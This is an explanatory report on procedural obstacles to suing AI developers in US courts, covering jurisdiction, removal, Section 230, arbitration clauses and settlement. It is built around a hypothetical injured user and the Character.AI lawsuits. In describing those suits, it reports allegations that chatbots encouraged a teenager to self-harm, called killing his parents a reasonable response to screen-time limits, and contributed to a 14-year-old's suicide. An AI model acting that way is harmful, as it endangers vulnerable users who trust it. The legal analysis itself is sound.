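# Procedural barriers to holding AI developers accountable in court

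## How a suit reaches a decision and where it can stop

People who say an AI system harmed them can sue its developer in a United States court. Since 2023, they have sued over false statements about them, copied books and articles, and deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. Many of these suits end, stall or settle before any court rules on the merits, that is, decides whether the defendant broke a legal duty and owes something for it. A procedural barrier is a rule that can end, move or delay a suit before that ruling.

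Most claims for injury fall under tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the purposes of tort law as compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it. State judges developed most of this law case by case, and it remains largely state law.

### The claims an injured user can bring

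Suppose Ana, who lives in Ohio, asks a chatbot how to clean a moldy bathroom. She follows the answer, mixes two cleaning products and breathes in a gas that scars her lungs. One company trained the chatbot's model, another runs the app, and their parent company in California holds most of the money. Lawyers use the term "layered companies" for a business divided among legal entities in this way.

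Ana could claim negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. She would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused it. To prove causation, she would have to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

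Under product liability, Ana would not have to prove carelessness. A commercial seller is liable for an injury if the product was defective when sold and the defect caused the harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for this stricter rule is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the consumer can. If the chatbot had instead told other users that Ana was a convicted thief, her claim would be for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation.

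### Choosing a court

Each state runs its own courts, separate from the federal courts, so Ana's lawyer first has to choose a system. State courts hear most tort cases and have the final word on their own state's law, according to the federal judiciary's guide *Comparing Federal & State Courts*. Federal courts hear disputes under federal statutes, such as copyright law. Under diversity jurisdiction, they can also hear a tort suit if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

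Injured people usually prefer state court, but when a case meets the diversity test, the defendants can move it to federal court if they all agree, as a law firm's guide, *Difference Between Federal and State Court*, explains. This move is called removal. If the federal court turns out to lack power over the case, the judge sends it back to state court, which is called remand. Congress widened the right to remove in 1875, partly to protect large business interests from alleged bias in state courts, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Differences Between Federal and State Courts* (2026).

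Layered ownership makes the diversity test harder to apply. A limited liability company (LLC) takes the citizenship of each of its owners, and a plaintiff may not know who they are, according to a committee note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2022). If the company that runs the app is an LLC with even one Ohio investor, Ana's suit cannot stay in federal court on diversity grounds. Since December 2022, the rules have required parties to disclose these citizenships at the outset, because courts and litigants were wasting work on cases that turned out not to belong in federal court.

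The court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant and usually depends on the defendant's ties to the place. Judges examine each company separately. The textbook chapter *Courts and the Legal Process* illustrates this with the Robinson family's suit over a car against companies including Volkswagen, its regional distributor and the retail dealer. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the Oklahoma courts had no jurisdiction over the distributor or the dealer, neither of which did business in Oklahoma. An Ohio court might likewise have power over the company that offers Ana the app but not over its parent company, which has the money.

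A plaintiff who sues in the wrong court can often file again in the right one, but Nolo, a publisher of legal guides, notes that the deadline for suing may have passed by then.

### The first motions

Ana files a complaint and formally delivers it to each defendant, a step called service of process. The defendants then generally have 21 days to answer. Before answering, they can file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the suit because it fails even if the alleged facts are true. California's state courts call one form of this motion a demurrer.

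U.S. Courts lists the usual arguments in such a motion. The court may lack jurisdiction, or service may have been defective. The complaint may not describe a legal wrong. Or the plaintiff may lack standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Ana has scarred lungs and hospital bills, so she should have little trouble showing standing. A neighbor who received the same answer from the chatbot but never mixed the products would have no injury to sue over.

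The developer can also raise Section 230 as a defense at this point. This 1996 federal statute protects online services from liability for content provided by someone else. Whether a chatbot's own answer counts as someone else's content is contested, but if the judge accepts the defense, the claim ends without anyone examining how the developer tested its model.

The terms of service that Ana accepted when she opened her account may contain two more obstacles. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. A forum-selection clause limits which courts may hear a dispute and could require an Ohio resident to sue in California. A defendant normally asks the court to enforce either clause at the start, because a company that litigates for a year and then demands arbitration risks losing the right to it.

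Ana has to meet these requirements with very little information. A federal complaint needs only "a short and plain statement" of the claim, but she must write it without the developer's test results, incident logs or internal messages, which she can get only later, if the suit isn't dismissed first.

### Discovery, trial and settlement

During discovery, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a suit against an AI developer, this may be the first time an outsider can force the company to show what it knew about a danger. Discovery is slow and expensive, and the parties often ask the judge to settle disputes over what they must produce.

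Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it if no factual dispute requires a trial and the law clearly favors the side that asked. Ana needs experts to explain why the chatbot answered as it did and what the gas did to her lungs, and federal judges must screen experts' qualifications and methods before letting them testify. If the judge excludes her expert on causation, she may lose at summary judgment.

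At trial she has to persuade a jury of six to twelve people that her account is more likely true than not, and in federal court the verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, down from 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. One group of cases makes the drop look larger. The more detailed *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* puts 162,125 of the 2025 cases in a single category of personal injury suits between citizens of different states, and only 115 of those reached trial. Without that category the share rises to about 0.6%, still far below the 1990 level.

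Trials also come late. The median time from filing to trial in federal civil cases was 33.7 months in the year to June 2026, and 38.4 months in the Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. A developer can release several new models in that time. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases* reports a median of 5.1 months for cases that ended without any court action in the year to September 2025.

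U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* notes that judges encourage the parties to settle and avoid the cost and delay of a trial. Ana may well prefer a guaranteed payment now to a verdict in three years. The terms of a settlement and the evidence behind it often stay private, so other users may never learn what went wrong.

### Appeal and collection

The losing side can appeal. A federal case goes to one of the courts of appeals, and after that a party can ask the Supreme Court to hear it, but the Court can usually refuse. An appeal delays Ana's payment if she wins at trial. If a judge dismissed her suit at the start, a successful appeal usually returns it to the stage where it stopped, perhaps a year or more later.

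A final judgment for the plaintiff gives her only a right to collect. A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages a court might award. In a layered business, the subsidiary that lost the case can be judgment-proof while its parent stays solvent. A company can also file for bankruptcy at any point in the suit, which triggers an automatic stay that halts most suits against it. Bankruptcy can also undo a judgment the plaintiff has already won. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition of the rules, a discharge, the order that frees a debtor from old debts, voids a judgment to the extent that it makes the debtor personally liable for a discharged debt. Some kinds of debt are exempt from discharge.

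### What a barrier does to a suit

A barrier can end a suit, move it, delay it or lower its settlement value, the sum both sides would accept to drop the dispute. The last effect usually accompanies one of the others. A defendant with a fair chance of winning its motion to dismiss will offer Ana less, and she has reason to take less. A barrier can therefore reduce what a developer expects to pay for harm even if no judge ever rules on it.

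Not every barrier is strictly procedural, and Rule 41 of the federal rules offers one way to tell which ones are. In the older wording printed in U.S. Reports' *Rules of Civil Procedure*, an involuntary dismissal counts as a decision "upon the merits" unless the judge specifies otherwise or the ground was lack of jurisdiction, improper venue (the wrong district) or a missing party. The phrase is narrower than it sounds. A study of the drafting history, quoted in *Dismissing Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 41* (2014), concluded that the drafters used it to mean "with prejudice", so that the plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again.

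Section 230 is on the other side of that line because it is an immunity, a rule about who can owe damages at all. A dismissal under it would normally bar Ana from suing again on the same claim. It still counts as a barrier here because it lets a court end a case at the first motion, without deciding whether the defendant was at fault.

| Barrier | Usual effect on the suit | Procedural in the strict sense? |
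|---|---|---|
| Lack of personal jurisdiction | Ends it in that court; the plaintiff may refile elsewhere if time remains | Yes |
| Defective service | Delays it | Yes |
| Removal and remand | Moves it, with delay | Yes |
| Lack of standing | Ends it in federal court | Yes |
| Forum-selection clause | Moves it to another court | Yes, though a contract creates it |
| Arbitration clause | Moves it out of court | Yes, though a contract creates it |
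| Section 230 | Ends the claims it covers | No, it is an immunity |
| Automatic stay | Delays it, sometimes for good | Yes |
| Layered companies | Can put the entity with the money out of reach | No, it is a fact about the defendant |
| Judgment-proof defendant | Lowers settlement value | No, it is a fact about the defendant |

### AI disputes in federal court opinions

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) examines which AI disputes federal judges write about. In April 2026, the University of Washington team searched the government's online collection of federal court opinions and found 727 that used the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559. The team developed its categories over five rounds of ten opinions each and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. Two people then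 checked a random 50. Agreement on topic was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in litigation, typically by a party who had filed papers written by a chatbot. Intellectual property accounted for 135 and consumer protection for 86. Only 38 fell under harmful conduct, the category closest to Ana's case, and some of those had little in common with hers. One involved a claim that a railroad relied on AI to monitor its tracks instead of measures such as fencing, and another a company's complaint that a firm had used its AI service without paying. In 15 of the 38, a person or organization affected by an AI system was suing the system's owner. After the team set aside the opinions about court papers, 44 of the rest involved generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, and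 25 of those 44 date from 2025.

Yu and Hutson compared the court opinions in their study with the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI failures and harms, and the mix of subjects was different. Discrimination or unequal performance across groups accounted for 147 incidents, about 15% of the total, whereas 22 opinions dealt with discrimination and bias, or 6% of those not about court papers. Another 261 incidents involved safety failures and limitations of AI systems, for which the team found no clear counterpart among its legal categories. Intellectual property was the subject of 135 opinions, but the nearest incident category contained two incidents.

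They attribute this to plaintiffs bringing the claims for which existing statutes provide a clear route. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because a single coder matched the two sets of categories, and an incident in the catalog may not have injured anyone with a reason to sue.

The study's evidence on procedural barriers is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Yu and Hutson write that thresholds such as standing and arbitration "often disposed of claims" before courts could consider the harm. They describe defendants who raise personal jurisdiction, standing, arbitration and Section 230, but they chose not to count legal arguments, so they have no figure to support "often". Their search also misses opinions that mention an "algorithm" but never artificial intelligence, and suits that settled before a judge wrote anything.

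The data don't cover state courts. FindLaw, a legal information site, puts combined criminal and civil filings at 65.5 million a year in state courts and 353,170 in federal courts. If Ana sued in an Ohio state court and the case stayed there, her suit would not appear in the data.

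## Garcia v. Character Technologies: which defendants a court can reach

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, including fictional figures, celebrities and therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, downloaded it in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, he became withdrawn within months, quit his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected that social media was a cause. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters and died by suicide.

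His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024 in the federal court in Orlando. Her statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), describes the case as the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. She named five defendants: Character Technologies, the startup that runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet, which she later dropped. The startup had far less money than Google, and both founders worked for Google by then, so it mattered a good deal whether she could keep the other defendants in the case.

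In her *Order* (2025), published as 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed which defendants the court could reach. Because she was ruling on motions to dismiss, she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

### Ties to Florida

A federal court in Florida can normally hear a suit like Garcia's against an out-of-state defendant only if Florida's long-arm statute covers the claim and the Constitution's guarantee of due process allows the suit. The statute lists the acts that expose out-of-state defendants to suit in Florida. Under the Supreme Court's 1945 decision in *International Shoe v. Washington*, due process requires the defendant to have enough "minimum contacts" with the state to make a suit there fair.

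A defendant's contacts with a state can give its courts two kinds of jurisdiction. Courts have general jurisdiction over a defendant that is at home in the state, and can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. A person is at home in the state where they permanently live, and a corporation is normally at home both where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. Courts have specific jurisdiction over a defendant from elsewhere only if the defendant deliberately directed some activity at the state, and only for claims connected to that activity.

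Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so Garcia had to rely on specific jurisdiction. She had a good argument for it because the company offered its app to people in Florida, charged Sewell $9.99 a month for the premium version and, she alleged, harmed him through the app. The company did not object to jurisdiction, so Judge Conway never had to rule on it. Under the federal rules, a defendant that leaves this objection out of its first motion loses it.

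Google did not object either, although it might have had a better case. It is also based in California, and Garcia accused it of supplying technology and computing power to another California company. Google does plenty of business in Florida, but most of it is unrelated to Character.AI. A successful objection would probably only have moved the claim to California, which may be why Google concentrated on denying responsibility for the app.

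The founders did object. Shazeer swore that he had never lived in Florida or done business there, and Garcia did not dispute it. She conceded that the founders' own ties to Florida satisfied neither the long-arm statute nor due process, but argued that the company's ties should count as theirs.

### The founders and the corporate veil

The law ordinarily treats a corporation as separate from its owners, which protects them from its debts. Under the alter-ego theory, a plaintiff can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold an owner liable. In Florida, the plaintiff must show that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the owner used the corporate form for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury.

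Garcia's complaint did not contain the phrase "alter ego", but Judge Conway found allegations in it that "conceivably could support" the theory. Garcia alleged that the founders directed the company, wrote much of its model, and created the company to get around Google's safety rules before returning to Google. The judge denied the founders' motions without prejudice, so they could refile after 90 days. In the meantime, Garcia could take jurisdictional discovery, that is, collect evidence on whether the court had power over the founders.

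Judge Conway postponed deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over the founders, but some accounts overstate the ruling. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, announced that the founders "were subject to the Court's jurisdiction due to their personal involvement".

In August 2025 both founders renewed their motions, as MLex reported in *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025). Shazeer had handed over about 430 documents by then, and both founders had given depositions by early September. The arguments are public because Garcia's Senate testimony included Shazeer's motion and her lawyers' response as attachments, although the response has many redactions.

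Shazeer argued that the alter-ego theory applies only if the company is a Florida resident, which Character Technologies is not. Several federal trial judges in Florida have taken that view. Garcia's lawyers responded with a 2021 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above those judges. They read it as allowing a court to treat a company's ties to the court's state as the shareholder's own, even if the company is not a resident there. If that reading is correct, Garcia had the stronger argument on this point.

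The two sides also described the company differently. Shazeer described it as an ordinary startup with its own board, accountants, payroll and offices, which raised about $43 million in 2021 and $150 million in March 2023, mostly from outside investors. Garcia's lawyers called him its chief executive, sole director and majority shareholder. Part of the disagreement may be about timing, because Shazeer said he became a minority shareholder when the 2023 funding closed. The funding probably closed only weeks before Sewell downloaded the app.

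Improper purpose looks like the weakest part of Garcia's theory. Her lawyers said Shazeer founded the company to release a kind of product Google considered too risky. He denied this and added that avoiding another company's safety rules, even recklessly, is not fraud. Judge Conway's order quotes an earlier decision that requires intentional wrongdoing committed through the corporation, and a risky product launch does not obviously meet that standard.

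Perhaps for this reason, Garcia's lawyers added an argument that did not depend on piercing the veil. They said that a company officer who personally directs a wrongful act at people in a state can be sued there. They relied on *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which the Supreme Court let a California entertainer sue a Florida writer and editor in California over an article about her. That article was about a Californian's career in California, whereas Shazeer launched an app for the whole country. Garcia's lawyers would have had to persuade the judge that a nationwide launch is aimed at Florida too.

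Judge Conway appears not to have ruled on the renewed motions before the parties settled. The founders had made the same objection in a Texas suit, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025), and the families there also replied that the founders were the company's alter egos. If the founders had won in Florida, Garcia would have had to file again in a state whose courts had power over them to pursue them, at extra cost and with less time left before the deadline.

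### The 2024 deal and Google's liability

Shazeer and De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI on the web about a year later. In May 2023 the startup began using Google's cloud services, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

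On August 2, 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google got a non-exclusive license to the startup's model, rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up its note. Google did not buy the company, so Character Technologies remained a separate business with its own legal liabilities. Garcia's complaint called what was left "a shell of a company". Shazeer said the company had enough money to operate for several years, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

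The deal came five months after Sewell's death, so it could not have contributed to it. To hold Google liable, Garcia had to connect Google to the version of the app that Sewell used.

Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for injuries from the finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it played a substantial role in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google employees had first built the underlying model, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialized chips. The alleged defect was that the model seemed too human, which led Sewell to read too much meaning into what it wrote.

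Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app, and that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in it. Judge Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if the startup had only used technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged more than that, and her allegations were enough for the claim to proceed for now.

Shazeer's later declaration, also attached to Garcia's testimony, suggests what evidence Google might have used to answer them. He swore that the startup built a new model without Google's code, data or trade secrets, though it drew on research he had published while at Google. He also said that Microsoft and Oracle provided most of the startup's computing power until March 2023, and that the startup considered another provider before signing with Google that May. If he is right, the app was online for months before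 Google's chips could have been essential to it. Shazeer was a defendant and now works for Google, so his word would not have settled the matter. Discovery was still under way.

Garcia's second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance, and ignoring warning signs is not enough to show knowledge. Google said it knew of no wrongdoing and had only invested in the startup and sold it services.

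Judge Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged both elements, knowledge and assistance. Google's researchers had documented the dangers of LaMDA, and Garcia said that the startup built Character.AI on it. On assistance, the judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that social media companies were not liable for the Islamic State's use of services open to everyone. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its cloud services to the startup's needs. The argument about knowledge is more fragile, because it depends on counting Google's worries about its own model as knowledge of a defect in another company's app. Evidence that the models had little in common would have weakened it considerably.

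Google and the founders also objected that the complaint lumped the defendants together. Google said that five of the eight claims against it treated them all as one entity. Judge Conway called the complaint "not a model of clarity" but held that it gave each defendant adequate notice of the claims. A stricter ruling would have made it much harder to sue businesses made up of several companies, since an outsider can rarely tell before discovery which company did what.

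### Speech and products

The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment. They argued that a chatbot's words are speech that users have a right to receive, and that the Constitution therefore barred all of Garcia's claims. If the judge had accepted this argument, the suit would have ended against every defendant.

The judge agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but she thought they had not explained how the chatbots resembled either. She reasoned that speech has to express something, and cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to a language model.

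The headline of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), is true only of the chatbot itself. Judge Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights. She left open whether users have a right to receive its output, and the defendants could have raised the point again with a fuller record. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called her analysis "cursory" and pointed out that the First Amendment had defeated similar claims against other media for decades.

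The defendants also argued that the app was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they have split over whether social media platforms are products. Judge Conway discussed a 2022 case in which a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product because the plaintiff blamed a car crash on the app's design. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

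Under this rule, Garcia's complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content are clearly about design. A character's messages about suicide are closer to expression. The characters' human mannerisms, such as a written stutter, are harder to classify because they are design choices that consist of words. The judge listed them as design choices, but the defendants would surely have disputed that at trial.

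Most of the other claims survived too, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Judge Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and that the defendants had not directed it at Garcia or engaged in it in her presence. Section 230 does not come up in the order.

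### The attempt to appeal

Character Technologies and Google wanted the Eleventh Circuit to review the decision immediately. A defendant that loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait until the case is over to appeal, but a federal judge can allow an earlier appeal on an important and disputed question of law. Two digital rights groups, CDT and EFF, supported the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), and FIRE filed its own brief.

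Judge Conway denied Character.AI and Google an immediate appeal in July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court could not review her ruling without analyzing Garcia's factual allegations.

The case therefore continued without an appeals court ruling on chatbot speech. No one had decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, what Google had known or contributed, or whether the founders had to defend themselves in Florida.

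### The settlement

A court filing of January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, both founders and Google, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, where Character.AI had tried to send claims to arbitration. The filings disclosed no terms, according to the Associated Press (2026).

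The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize their settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April 2026, and there has been no public report that anyone reopened the case.

Lawyers in other cases can still cite Judge Conway's order. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, and this one rests on allegations that nobody proved. Law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the order would encourage more suits, and warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope". The parties settled, so it is unknown whether Garcia would have won in the end.

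It also kept most of the evidence out of public view. Garcia told the Senate that she had not seen her son's final messages because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Her lawyers had read them and considered one their best evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death, but the public copy of their brief omits that message. The public copy also omits much of the founders' testimony about Google's safety concerns and the amount Shazeer made from the 2024 deal. Another family with a similar claim would have to fight for most of this material again.

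A family can still have good reasons to settle. The court could have dismissed the founders for lack of jurisdiction, and Google if it lacked the required knowledge. Garcia could also have lost the whole case on appeal if the Eleventh Circuit decided that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The defendants could have disputed causation by pointing to Sewell's diagnosis and his therapist's suspicion of social media, and a trial would have put his private conversations and his parents' decisions before a jury.

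Waiting for a trial was also risky. At the national median of 33.7 months from filing to trial, Garcia's case would have reached a jury around August 2027, ten months after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Unlike a jury's award of damages, a settlement can also include promises about how a company runs its product, but nobody outside the negotiations knows whether this one does.

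## The Texas Character.AI families: what an arbitration clause does

On December 9, 2024, less than two months after Garcia sued in Florida, two other mothers sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Alphabet in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. The public filings identify the families only by initials. A.F. sued on behalf of her son J.F., who was 17 and has autism, and A.R. sued on behalf of her daughter B.R., who was 11.

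A.F. alleged that J.F. began using Character.AI in 2023 and within months was having daily panic attacks, had lost 20 pounds and had cut his arm in front of his family. She found chatbot messages on his phone that encouraged him to hurt himself and described killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The claims were much like Garcia's, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The defendants asked a judge in Florida to reject such claims, but in Texas they asked for a private arbitrator to hear them instead of the court.

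### The request for arbitration

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce written arbitration agreements as they would other contracts. If a valid clause covers a dispute and one side asks for arbitration, the judge must order it and pause (stay) the suit. A court can overturn the arbitrator's decision (the award) only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or evident bias.

Character Technologies made its request on March 10, 2025, in a motion that A.F. later attached to her Senate statement, *Testimony of A.F* (2025). According to the company, J.F. opened his account on July 1, 2023, and had to tick a box accepting the terms of service. B.R. opened hers in August 2024, the company says, on a screen where pressing "Join" or "Continue" counted as acceptance. The terms required "any and all disputes or claims" between the user and the company, except those in small claims court,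 to go to JAMS, a private arbitration firm. They also contained a class waiver, under which users give up the right to sue as a group.

Before ordering arbitration, a judge normally decides whether the two sides made an arbitration agreement and whether it covers the claim. Character.AI's terms contained a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is enforceable and which disputes it covers. That left the judge to decide little more than whether the two sides had made an agreement. Under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision, a judge must honor a delegation clause unless the plaintiff challenges that clause specifically. An objection to the contract as a whole goes to the arbitrator.

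The families objected that J.F. and B.R. were children when they accepted the terms. A minor can generally disaffirm, or disown, a contract, and in their complaint the families disaffirmed every agreement the two had made with the company. Character Technologies replied that an arbitrator had to decide this objection because it challenged the whole contract. The company relied on *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago treated youth as a defense to an existing contract and left that defense to the arbitrator.

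MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reports that Google and the founders asked for arbitration on the same day. They relied on a clause that covered disputes between the user and Character.AI, but neither Google nor the founders were parties to it.

### Why the parents agreed to go

Two weeks later the parents responded that the clause was "buried" in the terms and did not bind children. But they agreed to let an arbitrator decide that question because the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them no practical choice, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025).

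The rules on appeals explain why. If a judge refuses to order arbitration, the Federal Arbitration Act lets the company appeal immediately, and the Supreme Court held in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) that the trial court must halt the case until the appeal is over. A plaintiff sent to arbitration usually cannot appeal immediately. The families could therefore have won the argument in Marshall and then waited a year or more for the appeals court. A.F. wrote that the company had made clear they would otherwise "be stuck in appeals for years". The defendants in Garcia's case had no comparable right to halt the case by appealing.

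In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted requests by Character Technologies, its founders and Google to arbitrate. His order was brief and referred to reasons he had given orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). The families had already agreed to arbitrate whether the terms were enforceable, so the order is weak evidence that a judge would hold a child to them.

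### Arbitration and the return to court

Most of what is known about the arbitration comes from A.F. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), which her lawyers signed, she said that the company was slow to pay the arbitrator's fees and used the process to make J.F. give a deposition. He was living in a residential treatment center at the time, and she testified that his mental health team had advised against the deposition. She said the company's lawyers had no more than ten minutes of questions for him. She also testified that the company "refused to participate" in the arbitration. Since the company took a deposition, she may have meant its delay in paying the fees.

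By October 1, 2025, one of the two families had won a partial award, a ruling on some of the issues, and had asked the court to lift the stay, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). Later that month, a magistrate judge lifted the stay for that family's child. The child was evidently J.F., because A.F. describes the win as hers in her answers. B.R.'s claims appear to have stayed in arbitration.

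Public accounts of the award differ. *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) says the family reported that the arbitrator had found J.F.'s claims to be outside the clause. In her answers, A.F. describes a finding that the clause was not enforceable against her son. If the arbitrator found that a minor could disown the clause, nearly every child who used the app could make the same argument. A finding that the clause did not cover J.F.'s claims would help far fewer of them.

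On January 6, 2026, the parties told the court that they had reached a settlement likely to resolve similar cases too, and asked for another stay (Mealey's, *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit*, 2026). It was one of a group of settlements that also ended Garcia's case. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability.

The suit had lasted almost 13 months. For J.F., about seven and a half of those months passed between the request for arbitration and the end of the stay, and his case then resumed where it had stopped. A.F. put the delay at ten months, but she counted from the complaint, which includes three months before the company asked for arbitration. B.R. spent the last ten months of the suit waiting for a decision on where her claims should be heard or for an arbitrator to hear them.

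The delay also deprived the families of evidence. According to A.F.'s answers, the Marshall court is known for fast discovery. By early September 2025, Garcia's lawyers had already questioned both founders, while the Texas families were still arguing about whether they could be in court.

### The $100 cap

Testifying under oath as Jane Doe at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025, A.F. said Character.AI was holding her son to a contract that "caps Character AI's liability at 100 dollars" (*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). A company spokesperson denied this in Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*, saying the company had never offered her $100 or "asserted that liability in Jane Doe's case is limited to $100".

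Character.AI's terms limit what a user can recover to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is more, and exclude damages for emotional distress, according to *Limitation of Liability and $100 Cap*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that monitors terms of service. The version J.F. accepted in 2023 may have differed. There is no public sign that the company tried to use the cap against A.F. Her written statement cites the company's arbitration motion to support her account of the cap, but the motion does not mention one.

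The cap might not have been enforceable. Character.AI's terms specify California law, which voids contract clauses that excuse a party from responsibility for its own fraud, willful injury or violation of law. In April 2025 the California Supreme Court held that this rule also covers limits on damages for willful injury. But a family that goes to arbitration still risks having the arbitrator enforce the cap, and that risk lowers the settlement it can expect.

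### Minors who disown the contract

Character Technologies had a second argument in case the judge ruled on the children's objection himself. A minor who disowns a contract cannot keep its benefits, and the company said both children meant to go on using the app. Someone had opened B.R.'s account on December 31, 2024, three weeks after she sued. The complaint alleged that J.F. would return to Character.AI "the first chance he gets". The company cited a 2015 federal appeals court decision that children who continued to use Facebook after suing it had not disowned its terms.

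The families argued that the app was designed to be hard for children to stop using. Under the company's argument, evidence of their difficulty stopping was also evidence that they had accepted the contract. The company responded in a footnote that addiction, even if proven, would not let a minor keep a contract's benefits while rejecting its obligations. That rule is reasonable for a minor who keeps a car and refuses to pay for it, but it fits poorly when the supposed benefit is what allegedly caused the harm.

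Later decisions suggest that the wording of a child's objection can determine whether a judge or an arbitrator decides it. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) describes a December 2025 case in which a minor had disowned "all contracts" with the game company Moon Active. The federal judge held that this challenged the contract as a whole, so the arbitrator had to decide it. A lawyer who wants a judge to decide should therefore challenge the delegation clause by name and give reasons specific to it. Children have also had some success. *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025) cites *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, a September 2025 decision from the same federal district in Texas, as an example of the problems that arise with such agreements when a minor downloads an app.

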